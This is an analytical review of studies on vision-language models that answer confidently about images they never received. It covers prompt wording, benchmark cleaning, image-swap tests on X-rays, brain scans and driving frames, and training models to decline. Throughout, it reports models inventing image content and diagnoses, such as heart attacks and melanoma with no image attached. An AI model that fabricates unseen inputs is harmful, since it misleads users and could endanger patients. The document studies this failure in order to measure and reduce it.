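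The required answer format can also determine the mirage rate. *Detect Before You Leap* (2026) uses nearly the same judge prompt on models that receive unrelated, blank or noise images. Its basic prompt says that no explanation is needed and asks for only the option letter on multiple-choice questions. A model that replies with a single letter cannot mention a missing image or express doubt, so every multiple-choice answer in the requested format counts as a mirage.

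*Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a test in which OpenAI removed the images from CharXiv, a benchmark of questions about charts, and measured how often models attempted an answer.

| Output requirements | GPT-5.1 Thinking | GPT-5.2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Strict, such as "Only output an integer" | 34.3% | 88.8% |
| Lenient | 34.1% | 54.0% |

Loosening the format requirements lowered GPT-5.2's rate of attempted answers by 34.8 points and left GPT-5.1's almost unchanged. GPT-5.2's rate was still 20 points higher than GPT-5.1's under the looser requirements, so the format explains only part of the difference.

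### Three added lines of text

Asadi and colleagues then repeated the Phantom-0 test with an added instruction of a kind common in evaluations. It described the model as a helpful vision-language assistant and continued, "Base your statements on the visual evidence in the data." Mirage rates rose, except in one of the models that ran with extended thinking. Most models now answered confidently 90–100% of the time rather than reporting that they had no visual evidence.

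The second line, "Number of attachments: 1", is a plain false availability statement. Placing it before the question also increased mirage rates sharply. Without the line, models noticed missing images more often in the companies' own chat interfaces than through the programming interface (API). The researchers suspect that the chat products have safeguards against this failure. With the line, mirage rates in the chat interfaces were similar to those through the API.

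Such a line can appear by accident in ordinary use, because software that passes images to a model may list the attachments in text. If the upload fails but the list remains, the prompt contains a false statement that the image is available.

The experiment on invented diagnoses used a similar line. The researchers told Gemini-3-Pro that one image was attached, asked it to describe the image and give a diagnosis, and attached nothing. They did this 200 times for each of five kinds of image: a skin mole, an electrocardiogram, a brain MRI, a chest X-ray and a pathology slide. "Normal" was among the most frequent results, as was the category for refusals, empty replies and remarks that the image was missing. Diseases as a group were more common, and they included heart attacks and melanoma. This fits the suggestion, made above for the brain-scan study, that mentioning imaging makes a model more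 likely to answer "ill". But the prompt also asked for a diagnosis, which tends to have the same effect.

The third line, unlike the other two, is true. It names the benchmark: "You are answering questions from the MicroVQA dataset." MicroVQA is a set of multiple-choice questions about microscope images. The test of this line measured accuracy without images, and Gemini-3-Pro's accuracy rose on both MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM, a set of medical examination questions. Asadi and colleagues infer that the model had learned regularities of the public datasets, and perhaps some of the test questions, and that the name helped it use what it had learned. The name might also work as a weak availability statement, since VQA stands for visual question answering. A made-up dataset name with the same ending would test that explanation.

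None of the three comparisons includes a null preamble, but the increases in mirage rate were large and nearly uniform across models, so length alone is unlikely to explain them. The evidence for the benchmark name is weaker because it comes from one model.

### Silent omission against stated absence

Researchers who build benchmarks often check for questions that need no image by removing the images, telling a model that they are missing and asking it to guess. Asadi and colleagues call this "guess-mode". They compared it with "mirage-mode", in which they removed the images without telling the model. They tested GPT-5.1 in both modes on MicroVQA, MedXpertQA-MM and MMMU-Pro, a collection of university-level questions in 30 subjects.

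In the silent condition, GPT-5.1 correctly answered 43.8% of MicroVQA questions, 43.9% of MedXpertQA-MM and 47.9% of MMMU-Pro. Random guessing would give 20% on the first two, which have five options per question, and 25% on MMMU-Pro, which has four in the version tested. The MMMU-Pro result is notable because the benchmark's makers had already filtered out questions that text-only models could solve.

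When the prompt stated the absence and asked for a guess, accuracy fell on all three benchmarks. On the two biomedical sets, silent omission did about as well as stated absence or better in every question category. On MMMU-Pro, it did better in 23 subjects, worse in 5 and equally well in 2. If the 28 subjects that differed had each been equally likely to go either way, independently of the others, a split at least this uneven would occur about once in 1,100 trials. The direction of the effect is therefore hard to attribute to chance, although the subject counts do not measure its size.

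Asadi and colleagues conclude that the model has at least two ways of answering. They argue that when the model is told the image is missing, it answers conservatively from the overt clues in the question, and that when it is not told, it behaves as though an image existed and constructs a plausible account of it, which lets it use hidden patterns that explicit guessing misses. They describe this interpretation as inferential, since they did not examine the model's internal workings. Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) provide some support in *Mirage Probes*. They examined the internal activity of two open models and found signs of two kinds of mirage, one driven by the text and one by a spurious internal image. However, both kinds occur when the model has not been told that the image is missing, so they do not correspond to the two ways of answering that Asadi and colleagues describe.

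The wording of the prompts allows another explanation. The guess condition added a passage to the system prompt that begins, "However, the image has been removed for this question," and then tells the model to take its best guess based on its knowledge and to write its reason for the answer. The lower accuracy could come from the statement that the image was removed, the instruction to guess, the request for a reason, or some combination of them.

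The silent condition also referred to images, because the researchers kept the system prompts from the ordinary evaluation. The MMMU-Pro prompt includes the instruction to answer "based on the provided image(s)", and the MedXpertQA-MM prompt refers to a provided medical image. With the images removed, these are false availability statements. GPT-5.1 therefore read in every condition that an image was provided, with or without a later statement that someone had removed it.

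Under either explanation, if a guess prompt lowers a model's accuracy, a benchmark builder who relies on that prompt will miss questions that the model can answer without the image.

### A condition that would separate the two explanations

The fact and the instruction can vary independently, which gives four conditions.

| Condition | Prompt states that the image is missing | Prompt asks for a guess and a reason |
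|---|---|---|
| Silent omission | no | no |
| Notice only | yes | no |
| Instruction only | no | yes |
| Guess prompt | yes | yes |

Asadi and colleagues ran the first and last of these conditions. The most informative one to add is notice only, which keeps the original wording but states that the image has been removed. If the model answers differently because the prompt admits the absence, accuracy under notice only should fall about as far as under the guess prompt. If the instruction is responsible, accuracy should stay near the silent level under notice only and fall under instruction only. An intermediate result would mean that both contribute.

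"Take your best guess" suggests that some information is missing, so the instruction-only condition is slightly confounded. A tester could replace the phrase with a plain request to choose an answer and write the reason. It would also help to vary the request for a reason separately, because OpenAI's figures show that output requirements alone can change what a model does when an image is missing.

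Declined answers need to be counted separately from wrong ones. Suppose a model scores 44% under silent omission and, when told that the image is missing, declines one question in ten at random. Its accuracy falls to 39.6%, although the answers it still gives are as good as before. Declining is what a user would want here, and the fall in accuracy would not show that the model had lost access to hidden patterns. The original prompts require exactly one answer, which discourages declining but does not rule it out.

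A notice that the image has been removed contradicts an instruction to use the image provided, and a model might do worse because of the contradiction. *I Don't Miss You, but I Do* (2026) avoids this by removing the withheld input from both the user's message and the list of inputs in the task description, so the prompt never refers to something absent. Applying this method to MicroVQA would mean removing the words "based on the microscopy image" from the system prompt. Many of the questions would still presuppose a picture, but the instructions would no longer claim that one is there. Comparing accuracy in this condition with accuracy in the original silent condition would measure the claim effect. Adding the notice to the new condition would measure the effect of admitting the absence without contradicting the instructions.

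### The mirage score

The mirage rate concerns how a model answers. A second measure, the mirage score, concerns how often it answers correctly:

mirage score = accuracy without images / accuracy with images × 100%

Asadi and colleagues calculated it for four models on six benchmarks, two of which consist of questions about videos. Without the images, the models kept on average 70–80% of their accuracy. Averages for individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%, and the medical benchmarks were towards the top of that range.

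The study also reports how many questions three of the models answered correctly without images on three benchmarks. Dividing each count by the number of questions in the benchmark gives the accuracy without images, and dividing that by the accuracy with images gives the scores below.

| Benchmark | Model | Without images (%) | With images (%) | Mirage score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA | GPT-5.1 | 43.8 | 61.5 | 71 |
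| MicroVQA | Gemini-2.5-Pro | 44.9 | 63.5 | 71 |
| MicroVQA | Gemini-3-Pro | 32.1 | 68.8 | 47 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | GPT-5.1 | 43.9 | 65.5 | 67 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini-2.5-Pro | 49.2 | 65.9 | 75 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini-3-Pro | 37.9 | 77.8 | 49 |
| MMMU-Pro | GPT-5.1 | 47.9 | 76.0 | 63 |
| MMMU-Pro | Gemini-2.5-Pro | 49.6 | 68.0 | 73 |
| MMMU-Pro | Gemini-3-Pro | 44.6 | 81.0 | 55 |

Gemini-3-Pro has the highest accuracy with images on each benchmark and the lowest without them. Its scores on MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM are below 50%, which means that images added more to its accuracy than it had achieved from text alone. On MicroVQA, its accuracy was 32.1% without images, and images added 36.7 points. This conflicts with the study's statement that accuracy without images exceeded the gain from images for every model on every benchmark. The statement and the published counts may come from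 different runs, but the counts don't support so broad a claim.

The mirage score also counts lucky guesses. On yes-or-no questions, a model that guesses at random without the images is right half the time. If it reaches 70% with the images, its mirage score is 71% (50/70), even though the text gave it no help. Part of the high score on VQA-RAD must come from such guesses, because its 430 test questions about radiology images are all yes-or-no.

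### A text-only model on a radiology benchmark

The Stanford researchers also tested how much a model could learn from the wording of a benchmark. They used ReXVQA, a set of about 696,000 four-option questions on 160,000 chest X-ray studies. With the images removed, they trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a text-only model with three billion parameters, on 100,000 of the public training questions. The training needed a single desktop-sized machine.

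On the held-out test set, this "super-guesser" beat every frontier multimodal model and surpassed radiologists by more than 10% on average. Memorised test questions are unlikely to explain the result, because the base model came out about nine months before the benchmark. The model also wrote explanations that resembled the reference ones, so a fluent description of an X-ray is not evidence that a model received the image.

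This test repeats the question-only baseline of 2015 on a larger scale, and like that baseline it measures the benchmark rather than how the frontier models use images. The comparison with radiologists also reflects the benchmark more than the radiologists' skill, because the text-only model was trained on 100,000 questions from the same source.

### How B-Clean filters a benchmark

Asadi and colleagues propose B-Clean, which removes suspect questions from an existing benchmark. Each candidate model first answers all the questions with the images silently omitted. B-Clean then removes every question that any candidate answered correctly, and the candidates answer the remaining questions with images. An optional step trains a text-only model on the benchmark's training set and the removed questions, then also removes any questions that model can answer. Asadi and colleagues did not include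 this step in their own test.

MicroVQA has 1,042 questions. Without images, GPT-5.1 answered 456 of them correctly, Gemini-2.5-Pro 468 and Gemini-3-Pro 335. Together, the three models answered 802 different questions correctly, and removing those left 240, or 23% of the benchmark. The same filtering left about a quarter of MedXpertQA-MM and MMMU-Pro.

A model can be right without an image because the text gives the answer away or because it picked the right letter by luck. B-Clean removes the question in both cases. Imagine a perfect benchmark of 1,042 five-option questions whose text is no help at all. A model guessing at random gets each question right with probability 1/5, so the probability that at least one of three independent models gets it right is

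1 − (4/5)³ = 0.488

The filter would discard about 508 questions from a benchmark with nothing wrong with it. With ten candidate models, it would discard 89% of the questions. The proportion removed therefore depends on the number of candidate models and answer options, and it overstates how many questions a model can answer from text.

A rough calculation shows how many of the actual correct answers could be lucky guesses. Suppose a model works out the answers to a share k of the questions from the text and guesses at random on the rest. Its accuracy is then k + (1 − k)/5. For GPT-5.1's 43.8% on MicroVQA, k is about 0.30, so roughly 310 of its 456 correct answers would come from the text and 146 from luck. If the text also lets the model rule out some wrong options, more of its guesses succeed and luck accounts for a larger share of the correct answers.

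If all three models relied on the same textual clues, they would tend to be right on the same questions. If their successes on MicroVQA had been statistically independent, about 219 questions would have survived the filter, close to the actual 240. The models' successes overlapped more on the other two benchmarks. The filter left 514 questions of MedXpertQA-MM and 428 of MMMU-Pro, compared with about 354 and 251 expected under independence. Shared clues are therefore easier to see in those two benchmarks than in MicroVQA, where the models' correct answers either came from different clues or involved a good deal of luck.

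Repeated runs would reduce the problem. A tester could ask each question five times, with the options in a new order each time, and remove the question only if a model answers correctly at least four times. A random guesser would do so on 0.7% of questions, so three random guessers would remove about 2% of the perfect benchmark instead of 49%.

The questions left after B-Clean are also a biased sample. On the 240 remaining MicroVQA questions, GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% with images, Gemini-2.5-Pro 22.1% and Gemini-3-Pro 23.2%, where random guessing would give 20%. The filter keeps questions that all three models answered incorrectly without the image. Some of those questions probably have wording that points to a wrong answer, which the models may choose even with the image. The filter would also tend to keep questions with faulty answer keys.

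Asadi and colleagues report that cleaning changed the ranking of the models on two of the three benchmarks. GPT-5.1 and Gemini-2.5-Pro swapped places on both, and after cleaning they were 1.1 points apart on MMMU-Pro and 2.0 points apart on MedXpertQA-MM. These differences amount to about five and ten questions, too few to establish which model is better. The researchers caution that cleaned scores are relative and do not apply to models that took no part in the cleaning.

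*ASTERISM* (2026), a benchmark published in November, applies a related filter to questions that come with several images. Its authors hide images by turning them grey, and leave the prompt and the number, order and size of the images unchanged. They then calculate what share of the accuracy gain from all the images a single image recovers:

recovery ratio = (one image − text only) / (all images − text only)

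A ratio near one means that one image helps about as much as all of them, and the authors removed items that models could largely solve with one image. The average contribution of random guessing cancels out, unlike in the mirage score, because both parts of the fraction are gains over text alone. Even on the items they kept, most of the models' wrong answers matched an answer the same model gave when shown only one image.

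### Newer models

Later models have superseded those in the Stanford study. In October, Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026) published measurements of ten open models in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*. They asked questions from ten domains, from chest X-rays to scanned documents, and supplied a black image or a wrong one. Before further training, the models produced mirages in 45.0% to 88.2% of cases. Training them to decline lowered these rates sharply.

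Unlike the judge in the Stanford study, theirs receives a caption of whatever image the model was given, so it does not mistake an accurate description of a wrong picture for a mirage. The researchers validated it against 420 human labels. The test also differs, because a black rectangle is still an image that a model can describe. The rates are therefore not directly comparable with those of Phantom-0, but they show that the failure persists when an uninformative picture replaces the missing one.

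Ahmed and colleagues also ran five commercial models without images. At least one of the five was right on 46.1% of the questions, but this includes lucky answers for the same reason that B-Clean's removed set does. Adding the image improved accuracy by between 1.2 and 77.3 points, depending on the domain, so an average over domains hides most of the variation.

Developers' own reports give partial evidence about frontier models. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) reports that Mythos 5.1 hallucinated inputs significantly less than earlier Claude models. The result comes from about 4,100 simulated sessions, in which another model set up the scenarios and a judge model scored the behaviour. The measure covers invented or misrepresented files, tool outputs and earlier user messages. It combines missing inputs with misreported ones and has no separate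 score for images, so it cannot replace a new run of Phantom-0 on these models.

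## Keeping the claim and replacing the image

Falsely stating that an image is available shows how much text alone can change a model's answer, but not how the model uses an image it does receive. A model's answer might change substantially when the prompt mentions a scan, yet the model might still use the scan's details when there is one. A complementary test keeps the statement and the question fixed and changes only the image. If the answer is the same whatever the image shows, the text was enough to produce it.

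Changing the text while keeping the image is no substitute for replacing the image. In *GroundBench*, Sattigeri (2026) showed models an image of an object, such as a washing machine, and asked what a robot should do with a named part of it. When the request named a different part of the same object, GPT-5's answer followed the new request in 86% of cases. The name alone could have suggested the action, since GPT-5 did no worse without the image when the prompt named the part. The result therefore doesn't show that GPT-5 found the new part in the image.

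### What each replacement tests

Replacements differ in how much of the original image they preserve.

| What the model receives | What a changed answer can indicate |
|---|---|
| The correct image in a second, identical call | Randomness in the model's answers |
| A blank image | A reaction to the image, possibly only to whether it is blank |
| Random pixels | The same, or a reaction to colour and texture |
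| An unrelated picture | A reaction to the kind of picture |
| A genuine image of the same kind from another case | A reaction to what distinguishes this case |

A blank rectangle differs from a patient's scan in almost every respect, so a changed answer is little help in working out which features the model used. An unchanged answer is more informative, because the model gave it without any image content. When the replacement is another patient's scan, a changed answer is the more informative result, because it suggests that the model responds to details of individual scans. An unchanged answer may only mean that the two patients have the same condition.

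### Randomness and blank frames in a driving simulator

Some hosted models give different answers to the same input, even at temperature zero, the setting meant to remove randomness. A tester who doesn't measure this variation may attribute random changes in the answers to the replacement image.

De Curtò, Plasencia and colleagues (2026) tested VLMs as drivers in *Visual Grounding in Zero-Shot Vision–Language Control* and included a repeated call in their tests. The models saw a simulated road from above and chose whether to go straight, slow down, stop, or steer left or right. For each of 144 frames, the researchers kept the prompt fixed and compared the model's action on the real frame with its action on a replacement. The table shows how often the action changed for four hosted models. A fifth, Kimi-K2.6, gave no usable answer in 28% of calls.

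| Model | Same frame again (%) | Blank (%) | Random pixels (%) | Frame from another traffic scenario (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 2.1 | 60.4 | 60.4 | 66.7 |
| Cosmos3-Super-Reasoner | 12.5 | 77.8 | 91.0 | 52.1 |
| MiniCPM-V-4.5 | 0.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 1.4 |
| Kimi-K3 | 79.2 | 77.1 | 81.2 | 79.2 |

MiniCPM-V-4.5 got the highest possible score on the blank test, but it hardly used what the frames showed. It slowed down on 142 of the 144 real frames and stopped whenever the frame was blank, random or missing. Its choices on the real frames had no detectable relation to the distance of the car ahead.

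Qwen2.5-VL-72B also stopped on every blank, random or missing frame, but on real frames its action depended on distance. The median distance to the car ahead was 5.0 metres when it stopped, 26.8 metres when it slowed and 33.2 metres when it steered left. It scored 60.4% on the blank test, lower than MiniCPM's 100%, only because it had already stopped on 57 of the real frames, so a blank could not change those answers. A model's score on the blank test therefore depends heavily on which answer it gives when it sees nothing. With worked examples in the prompt, Qwen scored 100% on this test but chose the same action 96% of the time.

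Even Qwen used the picture only partially. When the researchers flipped the frame horizontally, a model that understood the layout would have swapped left and right. Qwen did so on none of the 50 frames where it had chosen to steer, and it never chose right in any condition.

Kimi-K3 seems to depend on the image until one looks at the repeated call. De Curtò and colleagues define a noise floor s, the rate at which the model disagrees with itself on the same image, and subtract it from the disagreement with the blank:

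adjusted dependence = [1 − agreement(real, blank)] − s

For Kimi-K3, the adjusted dependence is 0.771 − 0.792 = −0.021. A conventional test had found a highly significant relation between image type and action, but de Curtò and colleagues classify the model as random with respect to the visual input, at least in the configuration they used. In an earlier run of the same experiment, its adjusted dependence was 0.160.

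The subtraction is a rough correction. Suppose a model answers "slow" to a real frame 60% of the time and "stop" otherwise, and always answers "slow" to a blank. Two calls with the real frame disagree 48% of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4), while a real frame and a blank disagree only 40% of the time. The adjusted dependence is therefore −0.08, even though blanking the frame changed the model's behaviour. A value near or below zero means single answers are too noisy for the comparison. A tester can avoid this problem by making several calls per image and comparing how often each action occurs.

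The battery also includes a positive control, which checks that the pictures contain the information the task needs. A simple program written for this simulator measured the distance to the car ahead from the pixels alone, with an average error of 0.090 metres. A model's failure to use the distance therefore can't be explained by missing information in the frames, though the distance may be harder to extract with a general model than with a purpose-built program.

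Driving scores would not have shown any of this. A policy that always slows down and uses no image travelled 15.7% farther than a scripted controller that was given the cars' true positions. The policy crashed in 3.1% of runs, compared with 37.5% for the controller.

### An unrelated picture in place of the brain scan

In the brain-scan study, C5 differs from C4 only in that it replaces the patient's scan with a picture of a dog or a stylised brain. Vu and Balloccu give approximate 95% intervals for the difference in F1 between the two conditions in four of the smaller models. A positive difference means F1 was higher with the wrong picture.

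| Model | C5 − C4, FOR2107 | C5 − C4, OASIS-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | +0.005 (−0.024 to +0.035) | +0.024 (−0.033 to +0.081) |
| Ministral-3-3B | −0.002 (−0.045 to +0.040) | +0.005 (−0.041 to +0.052) |
| InternVL3.5-4B | +0.147 (+0.090 to +0.205) | +0.020 (−0.017 to +0.055) |
| GLM-4.1V-9B | +0.012 (−0.030 to +0.052) | +0.067 (+0.002 to +0.132) |

Only two intervals exclude zero, and in both cases the model did better with the wrong picture. On FOR2107, the largest model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, scored 0.845 with the real scan and 0.848 with the replacement. On OASIS-3, it scored 0.775 and 0.778. Across the twelve models and both cohorts, F1 was higher with the wrong picture in 17 of 24 comparisons. The largest drops in F1 with the wrong picture were about 0.06, for LLaVA-OV-1.5-4B on FOR2107 and Qwen3-VL-32B on OASIS-3.

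The correct scan gave no consistent advantage in F1, but changing the picture still changed many of the answers from Ministral-3-3B and Qwen2.5-VL-72B. The published precision and recall imply that Ministral-3-3B labelled about 420 people in FOR2107 as depressed when it had their scans and about 560 when it had the unrelated picture. Its recall rose, its precision fell, and its F1 hardly changed. Qwen2.5-VL-72B labelled about 790 people as depressed with their scans and about 720 with the unrelated picture, also with little change in F1.

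One weakness of the test is that Vu and Balloccu pooled the results for the two pictures. The stylised brain has something in common with the scan mentioned in the prompt, whereas the dog contradicts the prompt. If the dog lowered a model's score and the brain raised it, the average could show no change.

The more serious weakness is that the patient's true regional brain volumes stayed in the text. If a model uses those volumes, the picture may add little, and replacing it would not hurt performance. The comparison measures only what the picture adds to the volumes, so it can't show that the models ignore imaging data altogether. Showing that would require replacing both the scan and the volumes, preferably with those of another participant who has the opposite diagnosis.

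The study also lacks a positive control like the one in the driving battery. Because the FOR2107 scans are weak evidence of depression, even a model that read them expertly might perform just as well without them.

### Swapping one patient's X-ray for another's

Lotfinia and colleagues used the more demanding kind of swap in their audit of eight systems on chest X-rays. They asked whether a particular finding, such as pneumonia, was present, then repeated the question with another patient's X-ray. The new patient had the same label for that finding in one version and the opposite label in the other. The table shows the share of originally correct answers that changed. The vision-only reference is a simple classifier that uses image features but not the question.

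| System | Changed, same label (%) | Changed, opposite label (%) | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision-only reference | 17.7 | 59.5 | 41.8 (38.8 to 44.8) |
| Gemma-4-26B | 22.3 | 53.6 | 30.9 (27.8 to 34.1) |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 23.9 | 53.5 | 29.6 (26.6 to 32.8) |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 25.7 | 48.4 | 22.7 (19.7 to 25.8) |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 13.6 | 15.0 | 1.4 (−1.0 to 3.9) |
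| LLaVA-Med-7B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 (0.0 to 0.0) |

(Gemma's difference is slightly smaller than its two rates imply because it declined to answer some questions.)

The difference between the two rates distinguishes a model that follows the finding from one that responds to any change of image. Mistral-Small-4-119B changed its answers about as often when the correct answer stayed the same as when it reversed. A single swap without labels would have shown that its answers depend on the image, but not that they fail to follow the finding. The difference also equals sensitivity plus specificity minus one, calculated on the replacement X-rays, so it is zero for any system that gives the same answer to every image, no matter how often that answer is right.

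The three VLMs that follow the finding still kept roughly half of their correct answers when the label reversed. The vision-only reference, which has no text, kept 40% of its own, so unchanged answers alone don't show that the VLMs relied on the text. Some unchanged answers must come from misreading the new X-ray, and the swap cannot separate those from answers given without using it. How often answers changed also depended on the finding. The four systems that use the image changed 67–92% of their correct answers on pneumonia and consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material), but three of the four changed only 2–6% on atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung.

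The replacement X-rays match the originals only in the label for the one finding. A patient with fluid around the lungs is also more likely to have a tube in the chest, so a model whose answers change with the label may be responding to the tube. The three VLMs' differences stayed clearly above zero when the comparison was restricted to X-rays taken from the same direction, which rules out direction as the explanation. X-rays edited to differ only in the finding would rule out more of these cues.

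Lotfinia and colleagues also replaced every X-ray with random noise or a photograph of a cat. Whenever the three VLMs answered at all, they answered "no", so their accuracy depended on how often "no" was correct. It is the correct answer to 750 of the 1,852 questions about findings (40%), but to none of the 452 questions where the finding is always present. On a set of healthy patients, always answering "no" would score 100%. A fall in accuracy after a blank or irrelevant picture is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the model's default answer, so the researchers based their categories on the swaps.

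They also blacked out the region where a radiologist had marked the finding. This changed 17.5–33.5% of the three VLMs' correct answers, whereas blacking out a rectangle of the same size in a far corner changed 3–10%. It isn't obvious how many answers should change. Two radiologists who read the blacked-out X-rays changed only 38.4% and 13.3% of their own correct answers, since signs of a finding often extend beyond the marked box.

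### A written report that already contains the answer

The chest X-ray audit gave the models a question and an image. The brain-scan study also gave them an informative written record, which could by itself make them less sensitive to the image. In *Modalens*, Cajas Ordóñez, Lange and colleagues (2026) measured how much difference such a text makes.

The researchers took 3,199 chest X-rays from 293 patients and asked the medical model MedGemma-27B 14 yes-or-no questions about each, giving 44,786 trials. Each trial used the original X-ray and then a substitute, usually an X-ray of the same patient from another examination. They ran every pair both with and without the radiologist's report on the original X-ray, and counted how often the substitution changed the answer.

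With the report, 4.26% of answers flipped, compared with 20.94% without it, a difference of 16.7 points (95% interval 15.6 to 17.7). An earlier version of the prompt, which did not explicitly ask for a yes or no, gave 4.70% with the report and 17.07% without it. The report also made flips less systematic. With the earlier prompt and the report present, answers flipped slightly less often when the label for the finding changed (4.30%) than when it did not (4.81%), so in this condition MedGemma resembles Mistral-Small-4-119B in the audit.

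Counting flipped answers misses the smaller effects of replacing the image. With the report, the margin log P(yes) − log P(no) moved by more than 0.5 in 32.2% of trials, although under 5% of answers flipped. The image still influenced the model's probabilities, but seldom enough to reverse an answer that the report supported. Without the report, the margin moved more than three times as much on average.

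A report adds length as well as information to the input, so Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues ran the equivalent of a null preamble in a smaller design with one question per X-ray.

| Text supplied with the question | Answers that flipped (%) |
|---|---|
| No report | 10.3 |
| Neutral prose of the same length | 8.2 |
| Standard clinical phrases | 7.1 |
| Full report | 1.4 |
| Report without the sentences on the finding | 11.6 |
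| One sentence stating the answer | 3.1 |

Neutral prose produced about a quarter of the full report's effect. Most of the rest seems to come from the sentences that answer the question, because removing them restored the model's sensitivity to the image, while a single sentence stating the answer removed most of that sensitivity. Warning the model that the report might be wrong or might not describe this image made almost no difference.

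The grid of preambles and images is meant to reveal this kind of interaction, though here a report takes the place of the claim. Adding the image raised balanced accuracy by 16.5 points when there was no report and lowered it by 5.3 points when there was one. A tester who always included the report would have concluded that MedGemma could get nothing from X-rays. The small content effects in the brain-scan study may have the same cause, since all its conditions include the written record.

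Low sensitivity to the image is not necessarily a fault here. A radiologist's report is expert evidence, and a doctor might sensibly give it more weight than a second look at the film. The labels in this study also come from the reports, so a model that departs from the report loses accuracy even if it has read the image correctly. The experiment measures what the model relies on, but judging whether that reliance is a mistake would need independent readings of the images.

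Removing the report also raised the flip rate by 13 to 20 points in two versions of Qwen3.5 and in LLaVA-NeXT. However, their answers did not become more accurate, and without the report none of these models read the substituted image better than chance on the question set used for that comparison.

### Why ordinary training may not teach a model to look

The experiments so far measure dependence on the image from outside. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, Ahmed and colleagues propose an explanation for why it can be so weak. Let Q be a question, V its image and A the correct answer, all drawn from the training data, and let p_θ be the probabilities that a model with parameters θ assigns to answers. The usual training loss is the average surprise at the correct answer:

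L(θ) = E[−log p_θ(A | Q, V)]

They define the grounding of the model as

G(θ) = E[KL(p_θ(· | Q, V) ‖ p_θ(· | Q, V′))]

where V′ is another image drawn independently from those that could accompany the same question. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, which is zero only when they are identical. G is therefore zero exactly when the model's answer probabilities never change with the image.

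G describes an idealised image swap. V′ has to be an image that could plausibly come with the question, so swapping two patients' X-rays comes close to this ideal, while substituting a blank image or a photo of a dog does not. G also detects changes in probability that leave the answer the same. If a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 with one X-ray and 0.6 with another, it answers "yes" both times, but the divergence is 0.23. Like a swap without labels, G measures how much the answers depend on the image, not how accurate they are, so a model whose answers change with the image for no good reason also has a positive G.

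The second quantity describes the data. Ahmed and colleagues call it text-sufficiency:

I(A; V | Q) = H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V)

H is entropy, the uncertainty about the answer given whatever follows the bar. The difference is the information the image adds once the question is known. The name is a little misleading, because the value is small when the text is nearly sufficient.

The main result takes two steps. The best possible model that uses the image assigns each answer its true probability given the question and the image, and its loss is H(A | Q, V). The best possible model that ignores the image assigns each answer its true probability given the question alone, and its loss is H(A | Q). Subtracting one from the other gives

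L(best without image) − L(best with image) = I(A; V | Q)

The penalty for ignoring images is thus equal to the information they add. Suppose the image always settles the answer to a yes-or-no question. If the wording makes both answers equally likely, the penalty for ignoring the image is ln 2, or 0.69, per question. If the wording predicts the answer 99% of the time, the penalty is 0.056. In a training set where the text determines the answer to 95% of the questions and leaves the other 5% at even odds, the average penalty is 0.035. A model that uses the images and one that ignores them would then have nearly the same loss.

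This shows that the loss can be a weak incentive to use the image, but not that any particular model has ignored that incentive. If ignoring the image carries any penalty, the best model still uses it. The argument also assumes an ideal model and unlimited data, and real training may fall well short of both. It is weakest in domains where the image greatly improves accuracy, so text-sufficiency cannot be the whole reason for mirages there.

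### Filling in the likely image

A further argument does not need the penalty to be small. Training data pair questions with the right images, so the loss never depends on what a model does with a blank or mismatched one. Ahmed and colleagues suggest that the model fills this gap by imputing an image, that is, by answering as if it had seen the kind of picture that usually accompanies the question:

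p_θ(a | q, no image) = ∫ p_θ(a | q, v) p̂(v | q) dv ≈ p_θ(a | q, v*)

Here p̂(v | q) is how likely image v is to accompany question q in the training data, and v* is the most likely image. Images tend to enter datasets because they show something notable, so the imputed scan would often be abnormal. This is consistent with Gemini-3-Pro diagnosing many diseases when no image was attached.

The formula is an assumption about how models behave, and it is hard to test from answers alone. If a model has learned the true probabilities, averaging its answers over the likely images gives p(a | q), the same distribution the best text-only model would produce. A model that fills in a typical scan could therefore give the same answers as one that uses only the wording.

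Some of the evidence counts against imputation. In the chest X-ray audit, the three VLMs whose answers follow the finding said "no" to images of noise or a cat when they answered at all, and Qwen2.5-VL-72B stopped its car when it saw nothing. A model that imputed a noteworthy X-ray or a typical stretch of road would have done neither. Those tasks allowed only short answers from a fixed list, so imputation may be more common when a model describes an image freely.

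### Training models to decline

If the problem is that training lacks unsuitable images, the obvious remedy is to add some. Ahmed and colleagues paired each of 3,000 questions with its correct image, a black image, a wrong image from the same domain and a wrong image from a different domain. The training target was the normal answer for the correct image and a statement declining to answer for the other three. Before this step, they trained each model's projector to match questions with their own images.

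They trained ten open models with the method, some of them several times with different random seeds, for 15 runs in all. On 1,000 held-out questions, the share of unsuitable images that led to a mirage fell in every run, from between 0.450 and 0.882 before training to between 0.029 and 0.181 after. All these figures are probably too high, because the automatic judge flagged more mirages than human annotators did.

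The kind of unsuitable image made a large difference. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, averaged over four runs, the rates were as follows.

| Image supplied | Mirage rate before | Mirage rate after |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.739 | 0.004 |
| Wrong, from another domain | 0.237 | 0.035 |
| Wrong, from the same domain | 0.375 | 0.244 |

A model can recognise a black rectangle without reading the question, but to reject a wrong image from the same domain, it has to compare the question with details of the picture. The improvement on these same-domain images was modest, and they are also the mistake users are most likely to make in practice, for example by attaching another patient's scan. Declining is sometimes the wrong response. If the question is whether an X-ray shows pneumonia, a model can answer it from any chest X-ray, and one that uses its input well should report what the new image shows, as in the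 swap tests. Ahmed and colleagues found few such pairs in their training data, but their human annotators disagreed on a third of the same-domain cases they checked.

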